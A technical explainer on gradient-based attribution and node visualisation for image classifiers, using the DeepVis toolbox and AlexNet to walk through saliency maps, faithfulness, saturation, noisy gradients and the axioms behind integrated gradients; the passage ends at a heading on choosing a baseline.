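# Explaining neural networks with gradients and node visualisation: the DeepVis example

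## The two questions these methods answer

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. With suitable weights, a network can name the main object in a photograph it was not trained on, but it outputs only the name. Nobody wrote the rules that lead from the pixels to the name, and reading through sixty million weights does not reveal them. Researchers have developed two kinds of method to investigate these rules. Gradient attribution estimates how much each part of an input mattered to the output. Node visualisation shows what the network's individual computing elements respond to.

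*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) offered both in one program, the DeepVis toolbox. The toolbox runs an image classifier on a photograph or a live webcam feed and displays the numbers inside the classifier. The classifier that comes with DeepVis is a convenient example because it is small by present standards, so any one of its layers fits on a computer screen.

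### What an image classifier computes

The DeepVis network is a near copy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The contest has 1000 classes, such as "tabby cat" and "computer keyboard". *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives AlexNet's size as about 650,000 nodes and 60 million weights. A node (also called a "unit" or "neuron") multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), applies a simple rule to the sum, and outputs a single number, its activation.

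The input is a colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 154,587 numbers in all. The software subtracts the average of the training images before the first layer, so an input value of zero represents the average rather than black.

The first layer is convolutional, which means that its nodes each take in a small patch of the image and share their weights. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from CS231n, work through AlexNet's numbers. A filter in this layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights plus a bias. The network lays the filter over one patch, computes the weighted sum, moves four pixels along and repeats. The filter fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down. (The AlexNet paper gives the image size as 224, which has confused many readers, since 224 − 11 does not divide by four.)

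The 55 × 55 activations that one filter produces form a channel. The layer has 96 filters, hence 96 channels and 290,400 nodes. If each node had its own weights, the layer would need more than 105 million parameters. Nodes in the same channel share weights, so it needs only 34,944. The designers reasoned that an edge worth detecting in one corner of a photograph is worth detecting in the others. Sharing also makes the network easier to inspect, because each channel applies one test across the whole photograph. Its activations form a small grey image in which bright spots mark where the photograph passes the test.

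Each node applies ReLU (rectified linear unit) to its sum. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so a sum of −3 gives an activation of 0 and a sum of 2 gives 2. Without a nonlinear rule like this, a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum. Some layers are followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of a channel. Pooling shrinks the channel and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

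The demonstration notebook of Caffe, the software library for which Yosinski and colleagues built DeepVis, lists the size of every layer in its own AlexNet variant:

| Layer | Output size | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| data | 3 × 227 × 227 | the image, minus the training average |
| conv1 | 96 × 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 filters, ReLU |
| pool1 | 96 × 27 × 27 | max-pooling |
| conv2 | 256 × 27 × 27 | 5 × 5 filters, ReLU |
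| pool2 | 256 × 13 × 13 | max-pooling |
| conv3, conv4 | 384 × 13 × 13 each | 3 × 3 filters, ReLU |
| conv5 | 256 × 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 filters, ReLU |
| pool5 | 256 × 6 × 6 | max-pooling |
| fc6, fc7 | 4096 each | every node takes in the whole previous layer, ReLU |
| fc8 | 1000 | class scores |
| prob | 1000 | softmax |

Two normalisation layers, after pool1 and pool2, rescale activations without changing these sizes. The conv5 layer matters most in what follows. It is the last convolutional layer and has 256 channels of 13 × 13 nodes, 43,264 nodes in total. Each conv5 node takes input from only a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the layer below, but the nodes there take input from neighbourhoods of their own, and so on down to the photograph, so a single conv5 node depends on a large patch of it. Each fc6 node takes input from all 9,216 values of pool5, so from fc6 onwards a node's position in its layer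 no longer corresponds to a place in the photograph.

The 1000 outputs of fc8 are the class scores, also called logits, with one raw number per class. Softmax turns them into probabilities. The probability of a class *c* with score *S<sub>c</sub>* is exp(*S<sub>c</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*S*) over all classes. On Caffe's sample photograph of a cat, the highest probability goes to "tabby", followed by "tiger cat", "Egyptian cat", "red fox" and "lynx".

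Softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so a class's probability can change even when its score does not. If three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.87. If the second score then drops from 3 to 1, the first class's probability rises to about 0.96, although the evidence for that class is unchanged. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses class scores instead of probabilities.

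### The gradient, and what it is for

Every step from pixels to class scores is ordinary arithmetic, so we can calculate how fast an output changes when a single input value changes slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each input value. For example, a small network might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, one hidden node with output *h* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*), and a score *S* = 3*h*. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, *h* is 3 and *S* is 9. The score rises by 3 for each unit of *h*, and *h* rises by 2 for each unit of *a*, so the rate for *a* is 3 × 2 = 6. Since *h* falls by 1 for each unit of *b*, the rate for *b* is 3 × (−1) = −3. Raising *a* by 0.1, to 2.1, raises the score by 0.6, to 9.6.

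Backpropagation is this multiplication of rates, the chain rule of calculus, carried out layer by layer from the output back to the input. Simonyan and colleagues wrote out how each kind of layer changes the rates. A convolutional layer applies its filters to them in flipped form. A max-pooling layer sends the whole rate to the position that held the largest value and nothing to the others. ReLU lets a rate through if the node's sum was positive and replaces it with zero if the sum was negative. In the small example, the sum is −1 at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so both rates are zero. Raising *a* to 2 would bring the score back to 9, but the gradient doesn't show this because it describes only small changes.

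One backward pass computes all 154,587 rates for a photograph. Setting each pixel to zero in turn and rerunning the network would take 51,529 forward passes, which Yosinski and colleagues rejected as too slow.

Training also uses gradients, but for a different purpose. A number called the loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. Backpropagation computes the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. AlexNet was trained this way for about a week on two graphics processors. To explain a trained network, one keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input image, so the gradient describes the network as it is.

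With the weights fixed, one can use such a gradient in two ways. One can compute it once, at a given photograph, to see how small changes to that photograph's pixels would affect the output. Or one can follow it, altering the image step by step to keep raising a chosen output, and examine the image that results. Simonyan and colleagues did both in the same paper and pointed out that only the first result is specific to a particular image.

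### Which parts mattered, and what a node responds to

Attribution methods answer the question of which parts of an input mattered to a particular output. Yosinski and colleagues published a screenshot of DeepVis processing a webcam picture of a cat, for which the network's top two predictions were "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard". An attribution for "Egyptian cat" assigns each pixel a number for its influence on that score, and an attribution for "computer keyboard" assigns the same pixels different numbers. The gradient is one way to get these numbers. A cruder way is to slide a grey square across the picture and record how the output changes at each position, a method that *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) traces to Zeiler and Fergus. If the "Egyptian cat" score falls sharply when the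 square covers the cat's face but barely changes when it covers the background, the face mattered. Grün and colleagues found that the square's colour affects the result, so the answer always depends on what replaces the covered part.

Node visualisation is used to find out what a node responds to across inputs. The standard example in DeepVis is channel 151 of conv5. Its activations rise wherever a human face appears in front of the webcam, and Yosinski and colleagues found that this holds when the face's size, pose and lighting change. The nine training images that activate the channel most all show human faces, but it also responds to the cat in the screenshot and to photographs of lions. ImageNet has no "face" class, so the network was never trained on labels that separate faces from other things.

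Neither answer implies the other. Suppose an attribution for "Egyptian cat" highlights the cat's face. At least two conv5 channels are active there. Channel 151 responds to faces of several species. The training images that activate channel 111 most strongly are all cats, and the images synthesised to activate it show catlike fur and ears. The network could rely on either channel, on both, or on others, so the attribution identifies the region but not what the network computes there.

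The reverse inference also fails. Channel 151 is active on the cat's face, but this does not show whether it affected the "Egyptian cat" score. Its activations still pass through pool5, fc6, fc7 and fc8, and their effects may raise the score, lower it or cancel out, depending on the weights along the way. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network developed face channels because faces are useful partial information for the final decision. That is a reasonable guess, but observing that a channel is active does not test it. Google Research acknowledged in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that its own earlier pictures of nodes also left out how the nodes connect to what the network does in practice.

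Papers do not always use separate terms for the two questions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which distinguishes them in similar terms, warns that some papers have used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Grün and colleagues use it for both, placing the grey square and the synthesised image under that heading in their taxonomy. The layer does not determine which question a method answers either, since one can attribute the activation of a conv5 node to pixels or synthesise an image for a class score.

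### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language-processing systems, but the same definitions apply to images. A highlight over a cat's face is plausible because people recognise cats by their faces, but somebody who had never run the network could have painted it by hand, so its plausibility doesn't show that it is faithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be worse than one with any other combination of the two qualities.

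An explanation can help people without showing how the model reached its answer, so asking people whether it helps doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without, because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also exclude correct labels, because an attribution for a misclassified photograph should show whatever produced the mistake, however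 odd it looks.

That leaves indirect tests, each of which rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that tests of heat maps assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. If so, erasing the parts that a map ranks highest should change the output. The independence is doubtful. For example, a score might depend on whichever of a cat's two ears gives the stronger activation. Erasing either ear alone would barely change the score, but erasing both would eliminate it, so a single number per ear cannot describe the effect. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption, and the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because different proxies can lead to different verdicts.

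Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail on some input, and a single counterexample is weak evidence against it. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

Claims about nodes have the same problem. The nine training images that most strongly activate channel 2 of conv5 make "dog-face detector" a plausible label, but in the DeepVis screenshot the channel also responds to flowers on a blanket. Yosinski and colleagues note that anyone who looked only at the top nine images would have missed this.

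Because of these difficulties, an investigator first computes a map for one output, corrects it for the known defects of raw gradients, and tests whether the corrected map depends on what the network computes. Even a map that passes this test does not show what the network does with the regions the map marks, so the investigator next inspects the nodes. This produces claims such as "this channel detects faces". Finally, the investigator tests these claims by trying inputs chosen to disprove them and by switching the channel off to see whether the output changes.

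## Computing and reading the gradient of an output

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient itself as the explanation. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed this in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), where they take the gradient of a class's probability at the input being explained. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to photographs four years later.

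They tried the method on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. The model's inputs are counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these tend to make compounds mutagenic and five others counteract the effect. Across 4512 test compounds, nine of the ten had positive gradients and all five that counteract the effect had negative ones. The method also revealed an exception that a single ranking of substructures for the whole data set would have hidden. Substructures called epoxides generally raise the predicted risk, but in steroids their gradient was close to zero, which agrees with an earlier finding that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic.

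### From a linear model to a network

Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier that needs no explanation method. In a linear model, the score of class *c* for an image *I* is

*S<sub>c</sub>*(*I*) = *w* · *I* + *b*,

where *w* · *I* means that each pixel value is multiplied by its own weight and the products are added up. One unit more of a pixel changes the score by that pixel's weight, whatever the other pixels contain. The weights are therefore the explanation, and their magnitudes rank the pixels.

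A deep network's score is not linear, but close to a given photograph *I*<sub>0</sub> a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

*S<sub>c</sub>*(*I*) ≈ *S<sub>c</sub>*(*I*<sub>0</sub>) + *w* · (*I* − *I*<sub>0</sub>),

where *w* is now the gradient of *S<sub>c</sub>* at *I*<sub>0</sub>. Multiplying out the bracket gives the linear model again, with *b* = *S<sub>c</sub>*(*I*<sub>0</sub>) − *w* · *I*<sub>0</sub>. The gradient plays the part of the weights, but only for this photograph and others very close to it. In a network made only of convolutions, ReLU and max-pooling, the approximation is exact until some node switches on or off or a different position wins a pooling step. Further away it can be wrong by any amount.

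For the DeepVis network and the class "tabby", the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the photograph forward through the network, keeping the activations.
2. Set the rate at the "tabby" node of fc8 to 1 and the rates at the other 999 nodes to 0.
3. Run one backward pass, which gives 3 × 227 × 227 rates.
4. Take the absolute value of every rate.
5. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three colour values.

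A pixel whose red, green and blue rates are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets the value 0.5. The result is a saliency map of 227 by 227 numbers. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, so their published maps are a little smoother than those from a single pass.

They expected the bright pixels to lie on the object and tested this in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet contest, where a program must name the object and draw a box around it. The map alone was not enough, because it tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object. They therefore took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's. A segmentation program called GraphCut used these samples to separate the object from the background,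 and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object region.

The top-5 error, which allows five guesses per photograph, was 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but its system was trained on boxes that people had drawn, while Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on class labels. Their entry from the year before, which was trained on boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same data. The 46.4% was a good result for 2013, and it shows that the gradient carries information about where objects are. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, partly because GraphCut also helped produce the boxes and partly because the contest compared them with boxes drawn by people. If a network recognised cows by the grass around them, a faithful map would highlight the grass and score poorly.

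### Which output to differentiate

Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability, and Simonyan and colleagues a class score. The two are related by a formula that follows from the definition of softmax. If *P<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of class *j* and ∇ stands for "the gradient of", then

∇*P<sub>c</sub>* = *P<sub>c</sub>* × Σ<sub>j</sub> *P<sub>j</sub>* (∇*S<sub>c</sub>* − ∇*S<sub>j</sub>*).

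The gradient of a class's probability compares the class with its rivals, weighting each rival by its own probability. Take three classes with scores of 5, 3 and 1. The first probability changes at a rate of 0.12 with respect to the first score and −0.10 with respect to the second. A pixel that affects only the second score therefore appears almost as brightly in the map for the first class as a pixel that affects only the first score equally strongly.

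The formula also implies that the whole gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident, because the rivals' probabilities are close to 0 when *P<sub>c</sub>* is close to 1. With two classes whose scores differ by 10, the probability changes only 0.000045 times as fast as the difference between the scores.

Class scores avoid both effects, but they have a more basic problem. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of them changes no probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can be any function *g* of the image. If we add a number that depends only on the top left corner of the photograph to all 1000 scores, the probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every photograph. But the gradient of every class score now contains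 ∇*g*, so a strong enough *g* makes every map highlight the top left corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, another ImageNet network, using heat maps from a related gradient method, Grad-CAM. The alteration strongly distorted the maps computed from scores and left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

This problem can also arise in networks that nobody has tampered with. Since *g* has no effect on the loss, nothing in the loss makes the part that all the scores share informative. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why ordinary maps look sensible. They suggest that the scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. A score's gradient would then show what makes the image more typical of the class, whether or not this separates it from other classes. When they trained a network with an extra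 term that improved this rough model, its gradients got better at picking out pixels that could be removed without loss of accuracy, and the opposite term made them worse. They conclude that it is best to avoid score gradients. The experiment supports a link between the quality of the rough model and the quality of the gradients, but they say it is still a conjecture that this link explains the maps of ordinary networks.

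A natural solution is to differentiate the difference between two scores, such as "tabby" minus "tiger cat". The shared function *g* cancels, and the gradient does not shrink when the network is confident. The map then shows only which pixels would tip the network from one class towards the other. Baehrens and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows how useful this contrast can be. For a "2" that the classifier distinguished from an "8", the explanation marked the pixels where extra strokes would have completed the 8. The classifier answered "2" partly because those pixels were blank.

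None of these options is best in general. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient methods varies considerably between scores and probabilities, and that scores gave better localisation. Anyone who publishes a map should at least state which output it explains.

One must also decide whether to keep the gradient's sign. A positive rate means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, not that the pixel's current value supports the class. In a photograph of a black cat, brightening the fur might well lower the "cat" score, and the rates would then be negative where the cat is. Taking absolute values keeps those pixels in the map, and in the same benchmark, gradient methods consistently depended on this step. For the molecules, however, the sign was the main result, because having more of a substructure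 has a fixed meaning. To compare two classes, one must subtract the signed gradients before taking absolute values.

### Sensitivity and contribution

All of these maps measure sensitivity, which is how the output would respond to a small change in the input. People who ask which parts of an input mattered usually want to know about contribution, which is how much of the output is due to each part. The difference is easy to see in a linear model, where the sensitivity to input *i* is its weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and the contribution of that input is *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, the weight times the input's value. An input with a weight of 5 and a value of 0 has a sensitivity of 5 but contributes nothing.

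Gradient times input applies the same idea to a network by multiplying each rate by the value of its input. A function with two inputs is enough to show where this fails:

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>) + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>.

As *x*<sub>1</sub> rises from 0 to 1, the ReLU term shrinks from 1 to 0 and *f* rises by 1. Above 1 the term stays at 0, so increasing *x*<sub>1</sub> further doesn't change *f*. The second input, *x*<sub>2</sub>, adds half its value to *f*. At the point (2, 1) the output is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5.

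| At the point (2, 1) | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fall in *f* when the input is set to zero | 1 | 0.5 |

Setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to zero removes two thirds of the output, even though the gradient with respect to *x*<sub>1</sub> is zero. This is called saturation, which happens when an input has passed the point where small changes to it affect the output. The gradient then misses the input's importance, and multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, since 2 × 0 is still 0.

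The missing amount is in the constant term of the linear approximation. Near (2, 1), *f* equals exactly 1 + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>. The contribution of *x*<sub>1</sub> is now part of the constant 1, which corresponds to *b* in the linear model, and gradient times input does not assign *b* to any input. In a ReLU network without biases, *b* is always zero and the products add up to the output, but the DeepVis network, like most networks, has biases.

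Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem. At the centre of a cluster of data points, where the class probability is highest, their gradient was zero even though one of the two inputs entirely determined the class. They proposed using second derivatives, which show the direction in which the probability falls fastest. That works at a rounded peak, but they note that it fails where the function is flat, and *f* is flat in *x*<sub>1</sub> at (2, 1). The information is available only further away, where *x*<sub>1</sub> is between 0 and 1, which is why methods such as integrated gradients collect gradients along a path of inputs.

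The last row of the table also depends on a choice of reference point, since it compares *f* with its value when an input is zero. Replacing *x*<sub>1</sub> with 1 instead doesn't lower *f* at all. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, observe that every method of this kind has a reference point, whether or not its users state it. For gradient times input the reference is zero, and what zero means depends on how the data is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits that gave the same outputs, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but gradient times input produced different maps. In the DeepVis network, zero is the average of the training images, so a pixel that matches the average gets an attribution of zero however much it matters.

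### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots. The dots may cluster on the object, but neighbouring pixels often have very different values, even where the photograph is smooth. The backward pass involves no randomness, so this apparent noise is the network's actual gradient. Researchers disagree about whether it reflects anything worth knowing.

Part of the explanation is that ReLU nodes switch on and off. Each switch makes the gradient jump, and a deep network has many such switches. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks with a single input and 200 nodes per hidden layer and plotted the gradient at 256 points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so nearby points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each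 value is unrelated to the next.

The gradients for two different inputs become less similar as a network gets deeper because the inputs share a smaller proportion of their active paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path adds the product of its weights if every node along it is on, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that any input switches on half the nodes in each layer, and that a quarter are on for both of two different inputs. Then each layer halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. As the weights are random, only shared paths make the two gradients similar, so their correlation after *L* layers is 1/2<sup>*L*</sup>, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers. The correlation falls far more slowly in residual networks, in which connections carry values past a layer and add them back in afterwards. With suitable rescaling,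 the predicted correlation after 100 layers is still 0.7.

These results apply before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. They also concern the gradients at two different inputs, not at two neighbouring pixels in one map. So shattering is a better explanation for why a tiny change to a photograph can produce a very different map than for the dots in any single map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes this instability and addresses it with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of the image.

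Max-pooling is probably a more direct cause of the dots, because it breaks up a smooth gradient by passing it back to only one position in each neighbourhood. Striding, where a filter moves several pixels at a time, adds a regular pattern. In the first layer of the DeepVis network, an 11-pixel filter moves in steps of four pixels, so each pixel away from the edges receives contributions from four, six or nine patches, depending on its position in the grid.

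In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gradient consists of high frequencies (rapid changes from pixel to pixel). In the residual network ResNet50, this share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy behaved similarly, so training cannot be the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly across the pooled inputs, clearly reduced the high-frequency share.

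Muzellec and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the gradient. The filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image about as well as the full one. Filtering also raised the plain gradient map's score from 0.18 to 0.28 on a test that deletes and inserts pixels in the order the map ranks them. This result is weaker evidence because they had tuned the filter to maximise the same score, although on other images, and because a second measure of faithfulness barely changed (0.40 before, 0.39 after). The benefit was also smaller for vision transformers, a newer type of network, so pooling is probably not the full explanation.

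Differentiation amplifies fine detail. For example, a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000*x*) in a score never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, which can hide a real trend with a slope of 1. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove more generally that taking a gradient amplifies each frequency in proportion to that frequency. Srinivas and Fleuret use the same kind of ripple to show that two networks with almost equal losses can have very different loss gradients, so using probabilities instead of scores doesn't avoid the problem.

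Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that some of the noise in gradient maps is real, because ReLU networks do use fine detail and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They trained networks that differed only in how much the corner of the ReLU was rounded, and sharper corners gave noisier gradients in all four experimental settings. On this view, filtering out the noise produces a map that describes a smoother network than the one that gave the answer. A result from Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, also suggests that fine detail matters. Their attribution method alters the coarse and fine detail of an image separately, and for two of the five networks they tested it worked best with the emphasis on fine detail.

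Both positions can be true, since pooling layers make gradients noisy even in an untrained network, and a trained network may also rely on fine detail. A single map cannot separate these two sources, however. A bright dot on a cat's ear shows that the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel, but it is poor evidence that removing the pixel would change the score much.

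## Correcting for saturation and noise

The gradient at a photograph describes only how the network responds to very small changes to that photograph. Two well-known corrections therefore average gradients from many inputs. Integrated gradients uses inputs along a line from a reference input to the photograph, mainly to correct for saturation, while SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the photograph, mainly to reduce noise in the gradient.

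### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of input *i* as

*IG<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* dα.

Here *F* is the output to explain, *x* is the input and *x′* is the baseline, a reference input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the image gradually brightens from black to the full photograph. The integral is the average gradient for input *i* along this line, and the factor in front multiplies it by the total change in input *i*.

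The function *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>) + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub> shows how this deals with saturation at (2, 1), where the gradient for *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0 even though *x*<sub>1</sub> contributes to the output. The line from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points (2α, α). The gradient for *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 on the first half of the line, where *x*<sub>1</sub> is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and *x*<sub>1</sub> changes by 2, so the attribution for *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1. The gradient for *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0.5 throughout and *x*<sub>2</sub> changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. The attributions sum to 1.5, which equals *f*(2, 1) − *f*(0, 0).

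This property, completeness, holds for any network whose output has a gradient almost everywhere along the line. By the chain rule, each small step changes the output by the sum of each input's gradient times its movement. Adding up the steps gives the total change in the output, which integrated gradients divides among the inputs.

The method also works when the network is so confident that the gradient of the class's probability is near zero. If the probability is low at the baseline, it must rise somewhere along the line, and the attributions add up to that rise. But the rise may happen early. Suppose there are two classes, and the difference between their scores grows evenly from 0 at the baseline to 10 at the photograph. The probability then makes about 90% of its rise in the first 30% of the line, so most of the attribution comes from faint versions of the photograph.

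Software replaces the integral with the average gradient at *m* evenly spaced points:

*IG<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) ≈ (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*) × (1/*m*) Σ<sub>k=1</sub><sup>m</sup> ∂*F*(*x′* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*.

For the two-input function and the baseline (0, 0), the results are:

| Steps *m* | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Sum | Required sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
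| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.5 |

A single step uses only the gradient at the input, so with a zero baseline it is the same as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the required value, though they used 100 to 1000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the sum every time and adding steps if it is off. The check takes little computation, since it needs only the outputs at the two ends of the line. But it can't confirm the individual attributions, because errors in different inputs can cancel. A map that assigned the whole 1.5 to *x*<sub>2</sub> would also pass.

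Sundararajan and colleagues visually compared the method with gradient times input on photographs and judged that its maps better reflected the distinctive features. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but a case from chemistry is more convincing because the attributions led to a defect that the researchers could confirm without them. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein, several atoms received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. As a result, atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond always contributed equally.

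### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method mainly with axioms, because every experiment they considered had the same weakness. If changing the highest-ranked pixels lowers a score, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may simply never have seen such an odd image. They therefore set out properties that any attribution method should have:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature's attribution is not zero.
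- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions, however they are built.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*).

The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation. Integrated gradients satisfies it because, when an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, the other features get zero attribution and that feature gets the whole difference in output. Integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance because gradients depend only on the function a network computes.

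Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is, in a sense, the only suitable method. They added two axioms. The "dummy" axiom requires that an input that never affects the output get zero attribution. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their attributions. They cited a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman as proof that only path methods satisfy these two axioms together with completeness and implementation invariance. A path method accumulates gradients as integrated gradients does, but may take any route from the baseline to the input. They then argued that only the straight line preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baseline values always get equal attributions.

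*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the claim about path methods is false as stated. Friedman's theorem is about dividing the cost of meeting several parties' demands, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions admits methods that the theorem rules out, such as one that uses a path on which an input overshoots its final value and comes back.

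Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this problem. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving the inputs towards their final values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average attributions over paths along which no input reverses direction. They extend the result to ReLU networks under mild conditions.

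The symmetry argument also has a gap. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that the axiom applies only when two inputs have equal values, so a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap by requiring that a change of units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. Among methods that follow a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. They also prove three other characterisations, each with its own extra assumptions.

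Limiting the choice to a single path matters because the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, also meets the requirements, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. It switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. For the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Integrated gradients gives *x*<sub>1</sub> the full 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> nothing, because *x*<sub>1</sub> is smaller at every point on the straight line between baseline and input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

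The example also shows that integrated gradients does not always correct for saturation. Setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to zero would bring the output to zero, yet *x*<sub>2</sub> receives zero attribution. This doesn't violate the sensitivity axiom, which applies only when the input differs from the baseline in a single feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and see their extra axioms as a guide to where integrated gradients is the better choice.

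### Choosing a baseline

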